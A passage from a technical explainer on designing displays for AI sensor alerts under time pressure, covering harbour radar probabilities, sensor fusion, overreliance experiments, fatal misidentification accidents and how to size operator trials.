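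Even a correctly named feature needs an explanation. In the X-rays, higher collarbones made a prediction of Black race less likely. The panel considered two explanations, bedside X-rays and curvature of the spine, but both would normally produce the opposite association. It then suggested that an unusual mix of patients in the training data might explain the result. That could be right, but the panel could have explained a result in either direction, so its explanation remains untested.

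Experiments can answer some of these questions. Researchers could photograph the same people with and without eyeliner to test whether eyeliner changes the classifier's output. Finding out whether a feature such as pale eyelids is a real sign of diabetes would require a study of patients. Lang and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes. They also say it is for understanding models and datasets and may not explain a particular output, so it would suit an analyst or investigator better than an operator responding to an alert.

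### Checking the conclusion instead

Operators who can't check why an AI reached a conclusion can often still check whether it is correct. A blood test shows whether a patient's haemoglobin is low, regardless of whether the classifier used blood vessels or eyeliner. If software uses ultrasound to detect a gas leak, a technician can brush soapy water on the pipe joint and look for bubbles. People who inspect only where an alarm sounds won't find the leaks it missed, so they should also inspect some joints where no alarm sounded.

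The harbour controller has 41 seconds, too little time to send a patrol boat, but could have a second sensor. As before, the figures are invented. One track in 100 is a boat, and the radar alarm's likelihood ratio of 19 makes 16% of alarms true. Suppose a thermal camera detects something at the same place for 80% of the boats that trigger an alarm and 8% of the false alarms. Its ratio is 0.80 / 0.08 = 10, so the odds become

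(1/99) × 19 × 10 = 1.92,

a probability of about 66%. In numbers of tracks, the camera confirms 76 of the 95 true alarms and about 40 of the 495 false ones.

If a second radar on the same mast replaced the camera, it would also confirm 80% of the boats. But it would pick up the same wave crests and false echoes as the first radar, so it would confirm 40% of the false alarms too. Its ratio would therefore be only 2, and the probability that a confirmed track is a boat would be only about 28%. The display would show the same message, "confirmed by second sensor", for the camera and the second radar. Engineers therefore need to measure the second ratio on tracks that have already triggered the first alarm. If they measured it on all tracks, the second radar would look much more useful than it is.

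A camera's failure to detect a boat is also evidence. The camera misses 20% of boats and detects nothing in 92% of false alarms, so when it detects nothing, the probability of a boat falls from 16% to 4%. That is still above the 2.2% at which the ferry should slow down, so the decision stays the same. The camera matters more on a winter night, when the probability after a radar alarm alone is 1.9%, enough only for a warning. If the camera confirms the alarm, the probability rises to 16% and the ferry should slow down.

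When there is no second sensor, the display can show how often similar alarms were right. If 9 of the last 60 alarms in similar weather were boats, the rate is 15%, with a margin of error from about 8% to 26%. It is hard to decide which alarms are similar, because the hidden cue may be what separates good predictions from bad ones. If the cue is interference at one radar station, that station's record doesn't show how accurate alarms from other stations are.

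Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend checking medical models separately by race, sex and age, which requires datasets to record patients' race when possible. Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 666 chest X-rays. Their model matched or beat radiologists at finding three conditions, but its miss rates differed much more between groups than the radiologists' did. This comparison can reveal such gaps without anyone knowing which image features the model used, but it can't identify their cause. Sutariya and Petersen note that such gaps in standard models tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

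### What each sensor contributed

Many systems combine their sensors before reaching a conclusion, so the operator sees one answer and may not know whether two sensors supported it. *Finding Explanations in AI Fusion of Electro-Optical/Passive Radio-Frequency Data* (2023) describes a system that tracks vehicles with a camera and three passive radio receivers, which listen without sending pulses. The software turns the radio data into histograms and processes the video to remove vehicles that aren't moving. It then uses canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weights a and b that maximise

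corr(a·x, b·y),

where x is the radio data and y is the camera data. The resulting combinations go into a neural network along with the other inputs. Another algorithm estimates how much each input affected the result in each test scenario, and found that the combinations could be almost as valuable as the video.

These contributions help an engineer decide whether the radio receivers are worth having, but an operator could easily misread them as corroboration. Canonical correlation picks out what the two sensors have in common, which can include a reaction to the same disturbance. A 40% contribution from the radio data would mean that the output depends on that data, not that the data independently supports the answer.

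For the harbour, listing the sensors separately would be clearer, using the decibans introduced earlier: starting odds −20, radar +13, thermal camera +10. With the second radar in place of the thermal camera, the last figure would be +3, with a note that it shares clutter with the first radar. This works only if the system keeps a separate result for each sensor, which a network that mixes the raw data from the start does not do.

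Another approach allows part of a sensor's evidence to remain undecided. *Explaining RADAR features for detecting spoofing attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Rastogi, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2022) uses Dempster-Shafer theory to judge whether an obstacle is moving or stationary. Each piece of evidence has a total weight of 1, split between "moving", "stationary" and "either", where "either" is the undecided share. Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence by multiplying each share of one by each share of the other, discarding the products that pair "moving" with "stationary", and scaling up the rest so that they total 1 again.

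The discarded part can be the most important thing to show. Suppose a radar gives 0.9 to "moving" and 0.1 to "either", while a camera gives 0.9 to "stationary" and 0.1 to "either". The contradiction accounts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the total. After scaling, the answer is 47% moving, 47% stationary and 5% undecided, which makes the sensors look unsure when both are confident and one is wrong. A display should report the 0.81 as a conflict, because it may be the only sign of a fault.

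The rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. But Rastogi and colleagues combine features such as speed and reflection strength from the same radar, so one bad echo could distort them all.

### Planted signals

The bad echo may be deliberate. Rastogi and colleagues describe attacks in which someone sends a false signal to a car's sensor, or alters the sensor's messages on the car's internal network, so that the car detects an obstacle that isn't there. A faithful display will then show the echo in the radar picture, correctly mark it on the heat map as the reason for the alarm, and accurately list it in the text as present on 19 of 20 turns.

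The probability will be wrong as well, because the likelihood ratio of 19 is based on past false alarms caused by waves, buoys and stray reflections, and someone who plants echoes can add any number of false alarms. If 500 planted echoes a month set off the harbour alarm, the share of true alarms would fall from 16% to 9%, while the display would still show 16%. Rastogi and colleagues also warn that an attacker could exploit explanations that are correct but easy to misinterpret.

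A second sensor of a different kind is a good defence against a false radio signal, since a planted echo gives off no heat for a thermal camera to detect. The defence is weaker if both sensors send their readings over the same network, where an intruder might change both. Sensors that fail independently in bad weather may therefore not do so during an attack. In daylight, the ferry's captain can check a radio warning without relying on either sensor by looking out of the window.

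## Choosing how much to show in the time available

A replay of earlier radar sweeps, a thermal image and a list of reasons all take time to review, and the harbour controller has 41 seconds. The designer has to choose how much evidence to show and when.

### From a label to the full recording

A display for the harbour could offer four levels of detail.

| Level | What the controller gets | What the controller still can't tell |
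|---|---|---|
| Label | "Small boat ahead of ferry" | How strong the evidence is, or what it consists of |
| Graded strength | The same, marked "warn ferry" or "slow ferry" | What the evidence consists of |
| Highlighted rendering | The latest radar picture with a box around the echo and "present on 19 of 20 turns" | How the echo moved or changed from turn to turn |
| Full recording | A replay of the last 20 turns, the chart and the thermal camera | Which parts matter, unless something marks them |

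Twenty turns cover a minute, so even at ten times normal speed the replay lasts six seconds. Watching it twice and then looking at the chart and the camera could easily take 30 seconds.

Each level can appear with the alert, after the operator has made a first judgement, or on request. Showing the AI's answer with the alert is fastest, but it makes anchoring more likely, which is the tendency to stay too close to the first information received. Asking for the operator's own judgement first reduces this risk but takes longer. Detail on request takes no time unless the operator asks for it, but an operator who believes a wrong label has little reason to ask. A display can also combine these timings, for example by showing the radar picture at once and the label ten seconds later.

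Extra detail is worth reading only if it could change what the operator does. After a harbour alarm, the ferry should already slow down, so more evidence for a boat would not change the decision. A large moored ship at the same distance lowers the chance of a boat to about 5%, and an empty thermal image lowers it to 4%, but neither alone changes the decision. If the two are independent, together they lower the chance to 1%, and a radio warning becomes a better choice than slowing down. The screen should therefore show the moored ship and the camera image first, side by side.

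### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested the order of advice on people recruited online. In the second of two experiments, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and players had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 and a correct but second-best one scored 0.5. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 alone.

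Some players saw the recommendation and a reason for it with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer. About half of the players had a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which turned red when time ran out.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
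| No timer, advice after an answer | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| Timer, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Timer, advice after an answer | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

Without the timer, the order of advice made no significant difference to any of the three measures. With the timer, players who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster and repeated more of the AI's mistakes, but their scores were not significantly lower. This is probably partly because accepting a second-best medicine counted as overreliance but still earned half a point. Players who rejected bad advice also didn't always find the right answer themselves.

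The better order depends on how much work is waiting. With the timer, advice first earned about 1.08 points a minute and advice afterwards 0.83, so someone with many puzzles waiting would score 30% more in the same time by seeing the advice first. A controller with a single alert gains nothing from finishing early, so a delay of 14 seconds out of 41 is acceptable if it helps catch a mistake. The true delay may also be shorter than 14 seconds, because the timer included a suggested extra 20 seconds for reconsidering the first answer.

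Players who overrelied on the advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. Swaroop and colleagues found that, among players who received a random mix of the arrangements under the timer, delaying the advice on hard puzzles raised the score of the more reliant half from 55% to 70%. The other half did about as well either way and were quicker when the advice came first. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a display could adapt the timing of its advice to the operator. A harbour system would need many alerts with known outcomes to identify the operators who overrely.

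In the first experiment, with 159 people, the timer switched on and off every five minutes. Players who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. A controller coming out of a busy period might also skim the next few alerts, even with plenty of time.

The puzzles leave out much of what makes sensor work difficult. Players had everything they needed on the screen and could confirm the AI's reason by reading the rules, but a controller has no such rules for deciding whether an echo is a boat. Players also had no experience with the aliens, whereas a controller knows the harbour, and a wrong prescription harmed no one. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they don't know whether experts under time pressure would behave the same way.

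### Doctors working against the clock

Two studies with medical professionals come closer to the controller's situation. The first, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gave 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each child, they had to decide, among other things, whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for brain surgery. A voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish deciding.

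Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them. In the last six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations when the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as with no support. They were 1.26 times as high with the collected findings alone, but that increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance. Neither display slowed decisions.

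In a third of the decisions, the clinician had already moved on to the next case when the recommendation appeared. Clinicians who were still on the case but had already chosen an answer seldom changed it. After a correct recommendation, they corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers, and wrong recommendations led them to abandon 2 of 31 right ones.

This makes the overall benefit harder to explain. The two displays were identical while the voice was still talking, yet the final answers clinicians chose during that time were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations, against 55% with the collected findings alone. A few clinicians later changed wrong answers, which excluded those answers from the 64% group, but there were too few to account for most of the gap. Some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may be luck.

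The second study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in microscope images. People can see these images, unlike radar echoes, but are poor at judging such percentages by eye. The experts assessed 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate, similar example images and markings on the detected cells. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images in each round.

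The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. Their average reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

A smaller average error did not mean better decisions. A common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so a change in the estimate matters most when it crosses that threshold. Following the AI moved the experts' estimates across the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones. The AI was highly accurate on only about half the images, so better software might correct more mistakes than it causes. But for a display in use, the average error alone would not have revealed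 the problem.

Of those 38 harmful changes, 19 occurred under the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger under the countdown (27.8 points versus 19.4), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. With so few cases and errors that varied widely, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The rise in reliance is better supported, because a test across all 28 experts found it statistically significant.

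### When people can check an alarm

Operators with little time may still want to look at the data before they act. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. In the first, participants had no data to check, and many ignored nearly all the alarms from unreliable systems.

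The second experiment, with 80 people, added a cross-check. A participant could open a menu, choose the container and, after a two-second delay, see an image of its heat distribution, which always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. The check took about eight seconds, during which the participant couldn't do the other task, ordering chemicals.

Ignored alarms almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, participants checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. They made the right decision on 98% of those alarms, the highest rate for any of the alarm systems, although this system was the least reliable. When 70% of alarms were true, they made the right decision on only 82%, because they often trusted the alarm and skipped the check.

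This checking took time from the other task. The groups whose alarms were true at most half the time averaged 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Participants were also more willing to risk a needless repair than a missed fault, although they lost the same number of points for either. This preference would be useful in the harbour, where a missed boat is far worse than a needless call.

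In the third experiment, 60 people had to inspect both temperature and pressure to check an alarm, which lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. Only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

A heavier workload had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 people had the shorter check and a third task, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. When only 10% of alarms were true, people now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. The harbour's rate of 16% is between these two, so a controller who also handles radio traffic and berthing might tend either to check alarms or to ignore them.

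The extra task also affected what people did when there was no alarm. In the second experiment, when the share of green lights that concealed a fault rose from 2% to 7%, participants went from checking none of the green lights to about 40%. With the extra task, they checked only 9%. A busy operator who has the raw data at hand may therefore look at it only when the software raises an alarm, and miss anything the software fails to detect.

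The experiments favored cross-checking in two ways. The heat image was always right, whereas a radar picture can contain a false echo. Also, once a participant opened the check, the container was held until they had finished, but a ferry at 20 knots travels 82 m during an eight-second check and 144 m during a 14-second one.

Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey tested graded alarms that operators could check in two studies, reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. When they made checking more demanding, graded alarms had no benefit over ordinary ones, although the levels might have been expected to help operators choose which alarms to check. The proportions of the different alert levels made no difference to performance either. The advantage that graded alarms had in the plant, where operators had nothing to check, may not carry over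 to a harbour where they have a radar picture.

False alarms also take up operators' time when there is no alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that systems prone to false alarms made people check more often after alarms and in the absence of an alarm when the situation seemed risky.

### Detail on request, and detail in sentences

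A "show more" button lets operators choose how much detail to see in the time they have. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of choice with a decision aid for controlling uninhabited vehicles. Showing more of the aid's information helped people use its advice accurately, but letting them choose how much to see did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting. So if a highlighted rendering fits within the deadline, the designer has reason to show it by default.

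Written explanations are harder to fit into the time available. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares showing people an AI prediction alone with adding an explanation written by a language model. The explanations changed how often people followed the AI but not their overall accuracy. People were more likely to follow correct predictions than wrong ones, especially when they saw the prediction alone.

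The most persuasive texts also made people much slower, though response times varied a great deal. Timing started only after the last word appeared, so the full delay was longer than the published times. A sentence that appears word by word could use up several seconds before the controller begins to decide.

A long pause before a decision does not guarantee that the operator has examined the evidence. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often, although the increase in deference was a trend and not a firm result.

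### Three alerts a minute

The 590 harbour alarms a month come to about 20 a day, so two rarely overlap. But suppose a regatta fills the harbour with small boats and the software raises three alerts a minute, of which about 80% are clear and 20% are ambiguous. The figures below are invented.

| Level | Time | Correct on clear alerts | Correct on ambiguous alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 4 s | 90% | 60% |
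| Highlighted rendering | 12 s | 92% | 70% |
| Full review | 30 s | – | 85% |

If the controller uses only labels, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% of decisions are correct. With highlighted renderings for every alert, 87.6% are correct. The controller could instead accept the label on clear alerts and fully review only the ambiguous ones. Then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85 = 89% of decisions are correct, and the average alert takes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2 seconds, less than with highlighted renderings for every alert.

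The controller cannot fully review every alert in time, even though a review takes 30 seconds and the limit is 41, because a new alert arrives every 20 seconds. The controller finishes reviewing the second alert 40 seconds after it appeared, barely in time, and the third 50 seconds after it appeared, which is too late. After an hour, 180 alerts have arrived and the controller has reviewed 120.

Selective review works only if the software correctly identifies the ambiguous alerts. If it marks half of them as clear, the controller accepts their labels and the share of correct decisions falls to 86.5%, below the figure for renderings. The two methods are equally accurate when the software marks 28% of the ambiguous alerts as clear. Calibration therefore matters most for the alerts marked as clear, because nobody will examine them. A classifier that relies on one station's interference could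 be wrong about many alerts and still mark them all as clear.

Alerts also bunch together. If they arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the controller takes them in order, the average wait before the controller starts on one is

λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S])),

where S is the time an alert takes and E means the average. Here λ is 0.05. With selective review, E[S] is 9.2 and E[S²] is 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 30² = 192.8, which gives a wait of 8.9 seconds. An ambiguous alert then takes 38.9 seconds on average from arrival to decision. That is inside the deadline, but about 27% of ambiguous alerts would still miss it, along with about 6% of the clear ones stuck behind them.

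| Approach | Correct, if no alert has to wait | Correct and on time, if alerts arrive at random |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for all | 84% | 84% |
| Renderings for all | 87.6% | 81% |
| Full review of ambiguous alerts | 89% | 80% |

The ranking reverses, and the crudest display performs best. The controller can avoid most of the loss by starting a full review only when at least 30 seconds remain and otherwise accepting the label. About 88% of decisions are then both correct and on time. The software can apply this rule by removing the review button when less than 30 seconds remain, so the controller doesn't have to work out whether there is enough time.

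Slowing the ferries to 15 knots during the regatta would work about as well. The deadline would grow to 89 seconds, only about 2% of ambiguous alerts would miss it, and selective review would again reach about 88%.

These percentages give equal weight to a missed boat and a needless call, but the two are not equally bad in the harbour. The difference matters most when an alert reaches its deadline without a decision. The system should then call the ferry, because doing nothing would ignore an alarm that justifies a call.

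## Testing the display before and after it enters service

Tests should give operators a minute to decide and another job to do, because a display that looks clear in an office can still fail under those conditions. Official investigations of three fatal accidents show what the tests should cover. In each case, the sensors detected a real object, and people or software mistook it for something else. Investigators found weaknesses in the displays in two of the cases but never blamed a display alone.

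### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) recovered the ship's data tapes, which showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. The ship's combat system, Aegis, followed fixed rules. It tracked the aircraft but could not identify its type, and the crew made the identification.

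Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. A crew member selected the airliner on his console and saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But his query device did not follow the selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds it kept listening for replies from the airport the airliner had left. Military aircraft also used that airport, and the code may have come from one parked there. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens.

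Those screens showed position, course and speed but not live altitude, which appeared only on a small readout at each console. Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the readouts would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him.

About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. He decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

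The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. They thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. They found no negligence by the crew and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly close to a battle. The American military was investigating its own ship, and it did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

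The investigators recommended considering whether to show altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the query device follow the selected aircraft. The senior officers who reviewed their report disagreed about how much the altitude error had mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

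### Two friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's radar had tracked the aircraft as it descended towards its base, and the aircraft's transponder had not responded. The software compared the flight path and the lack of a response with fixed criteria and classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

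The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors:

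- the classification criteria
- the rules of engagement
- the firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's isolation from other units
- its identification procedures
- a transponder fault that the aircrew did not know about
- the planning of routes and airspace
- misleading instructions for flying without a working transponder

The list did not include the display, but the battery's isolation limited what the crew could see. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

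In the same war, a Patriot battery shot down an American aircraft that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing one person. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed both cases and identified three shortfalls: the transponder system performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and there were problems with how Patriot operated, including its displays, its software and the crews' training to trust that software. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) cites an Army briefing that said control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had faded.

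These mistakes were especially hard to avoid because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. The two friendly aircraft lost amount to about one per 20,000 missions, but they also make up two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. At one loss per 20,000 missions, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of producing even one such mistake.

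### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The timeline below comes from the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
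|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never detected that the woman was crossing the road. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 52 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even within its own limits on braking.

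By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had determined that a collision was imminent. A fixed rule then delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the car alerted its driver after that second, about 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact.

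The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It did not blame the car's screen, and no image on the screen would have helped a driver who wasn't looking.

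This test car probably used learned models to recognise objects, as such cars normally do. But engineers had written the rules that discarded the earlier positions and delayed braking, so a display that explained only the learned models would have shown neither rule.

### Testing with known objects

The cheapest tests, which need few or no operators, should come first. To test whether the display represents the measurement faithfully, engineers set out objects of known position, speed and echo strength and check how each one appears on the screen.

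For radar, they can use corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles. A reflector made of three triangular plates has a radar cross-section, a measure of echo strength, of

A = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²),

where a is the length of the edges along which the plates meet and λ is the wavelength. At the harbour radar's 3.2 cm, a 30 cm reflector has a cross-section of 33 m² and a 15 cm one has 2.1 m². The smaller one's echo is 16 times weaker, or 12 decibels. On a display that spreads 25 decibels over 256 greys, the two should differ by about 123 greys. If both come out white, clipping has removed the difference.

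Engineers can test an ultrasonic microphone with tones of known frequency, and an EEG amplifier with small known voltages. In the harbour, they can anchor a small boat beside a large ship and check whether the small boat disappears from the screen. They should also record a stretch of empty water. Any boat that appears on the screen for that recording must come from the processing or, in a learned translation, from the model.

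People who don't know where the objects are then mark what they see. If a reflector is in the raw data but not in the picture, the rendering has lost it. If it is in the picture and nobody marks it, the cause is more likely to be its size, its brightness or the viewers' training.

Such a test might have exposed the problem with the query device on the Vincennes. Engineers would need one aircraft to take off while a parked one nearby answered with a military code. They would know which aircraft sent the code and could see whether the console linked it to the wrong one.

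### Testing the reasons

The next tests measure the display's fidelity to the model. They include the deletion and randomisation checks described earlier, and a test in which engineers decide the right answer in advance. The engineers train a copy of the classifier on recordings in which an artificial interference pattern appears with every boat and nowhere else. They then add the pattern to recordings of empty water. If the boat score jumps, the copy relies on the pattern, and a faithful heat map should highlight it. A heat map that highlights only the hull in the boat recordings has failed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the real model may work differently from the copy.

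The tests also need to cover the software around the model. A screen in the Tempe car that read "bicycle, next lane" 2.5 seconds before impact would have reported the software's conclusion accurately, but it would not have shown that the software had just discarded the object's earlier positions. Engineers could find a rule that discards positions when an object's label changes by replaying the same sensor data with the label held constant. If the predicted path differs from the original, the display should show that a new label can change the prediction.

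### Trials with operators

Only a trial can show whether people make better decisions with the display. The participants should be similar to its future users, but such participants are uncommon in research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on when people rely on AI advice. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI.

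Each alert in a trial should end when it would in service, and participants should also handle their other usual tasks, such as radio traffic. A display meant for a team should be tested with a team. On the Vincennes, the false report of a descent went from a petty officer to an adviser and then to the captain, so testing one person at one console would have missed the problem. The investigators recommended missile exercises in which some of the target drones fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. General Crist also suggested measuring how well people cope with overload and stress in simulated battles.

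The AI system must be wrong in some of the trials. Ideally, these errors should be ones the classifier has really made, including boats it failed to report, because people may spot a randomly changed label too easily. The Patriot crew had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than to identify false alarms, so they would have scored very well in a trial with only correct alarms.

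Researchers should assign participants at random to the new display or the existing one and use the same alerts for both. A group without AI support shows how difficult the alerts are.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct |
| Decision time | Time from the alert to the choice, and the share of choices that miss the deadline |
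| Overreliance | Share of wrong AI answers that the person repeats |
| Underreliance | Share of correct AI answers that the person rejects |

An average decision time can be misleading. If eight decisions take 25 seconds each and two take 60, the average is 32 seconds, which is within the harbour controller's 41-second deadline. But two of the ten decisions came too late, and a correct answer after the deadline should count as a failure.

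Both reliance measures are necessary. Someone who rejects everything the AI system reports has an overreliance of zero and an underreliance of 100%.

Participants who repeat the AI's wrong answers appear to over-rely on it, but some may have made the same mistakes without it. Suppose participants repeat 59% of the AI's wrong answers, and people working without the AI make the same mistakes 30% of the time. The AI then accounts for only about 29 of those 59 percentage points. Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's answer shows more directly who changed their mind. However, answering first can reduce overreliance, so the trial should use that order only if operators will also answer first when the display is in service.

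Researchers often ask participants how much they trust a system, which is quicker than measuring any of this. But trust is an attitude, and it can differ from how much people rely on the system in practice. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system simply because it agrees with them, or may distrust it and still have to rely on it. A rating can show that operators dislike a display, but not whether they reject the alarms they should. In the drone experiment described earlier, the chat and the dashboard got almost identical trust ratings, yet chat users kept fewer of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

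### How many trials are enough

Suppose engineers hope that a new display will reduce overreliance from 0.59 to 0.44, the difference that Swaroop and colleagues found when players under time pressure answered before seeing the advice. The number of wrong AI answers needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation gives

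n = 7.84 × (0.242 + 0.246) / 0.0225 = 170.

If the AI is wrong one time in ten, each group must review about 1,700 alerts to see 170 wrong answers. At 41 seconds per alert, that takes about 19 hours per group. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about four times as many alerts.

The formula assumes that every trial is independent, which is true only if each person sees a single wrong answer. Some people overrely consistently, as Swaroop and colleagues found, so six answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of six people. The usual correction multiplies n by

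1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of wrong answers each person sees. The correlation ρ measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. The table assumes a ρ of 0.2 and an AI that is wrong one time in ten.

| Wrong AI answers per person | Alerts per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 170 |
| 6 | 60 | 57 |
| 17 | 170 | 42 |
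| 60 | 600 | 37 |

Longer sessions soon stop reducing the number of people needed. With this correlation, each group needs at least 34, however many alerts each person sees. The analysis also has to account for differences between people, for example with a statistical model that estimates each person's tendency to follow the AI.

The same problem applies to the alerts. If all participants see the same six wrong answers, the result may depend on something unusual about those six, so they should get different selections from a larger set.

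Few harbours employ 34 controllers, let alone 68. Several ports could run the trial together, or each controller could use both displays, with half starting on the new one. Comparing controllers with themselves usually requires fewer participants, but habits learned on the first display can carry over to the second, and no controller should see the same alert twice.

### Adding errors to the trial

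Adding more errors is quicker. If the AI is wrong one time in three, each group needs only 510 alerts to get 170 wrong answers, instead of 1,700. But people notice how reliable a system is, so they may start checking everything, and the trial will then show less overreliance than there would be in the harbour.

Extra errors can also make the worse display look better. Suppose operators with display A follow 95% of correct AI answers and overrule 41% of wrong ones. With display B, they follow 90% and overrule 56%. Each decision has two options, so overruling a wrong answer produces the right one.

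| | Correct with display A | Correct with display B |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong one time in three | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| AI wrong one time in ten | 89.6% | 86.6% |

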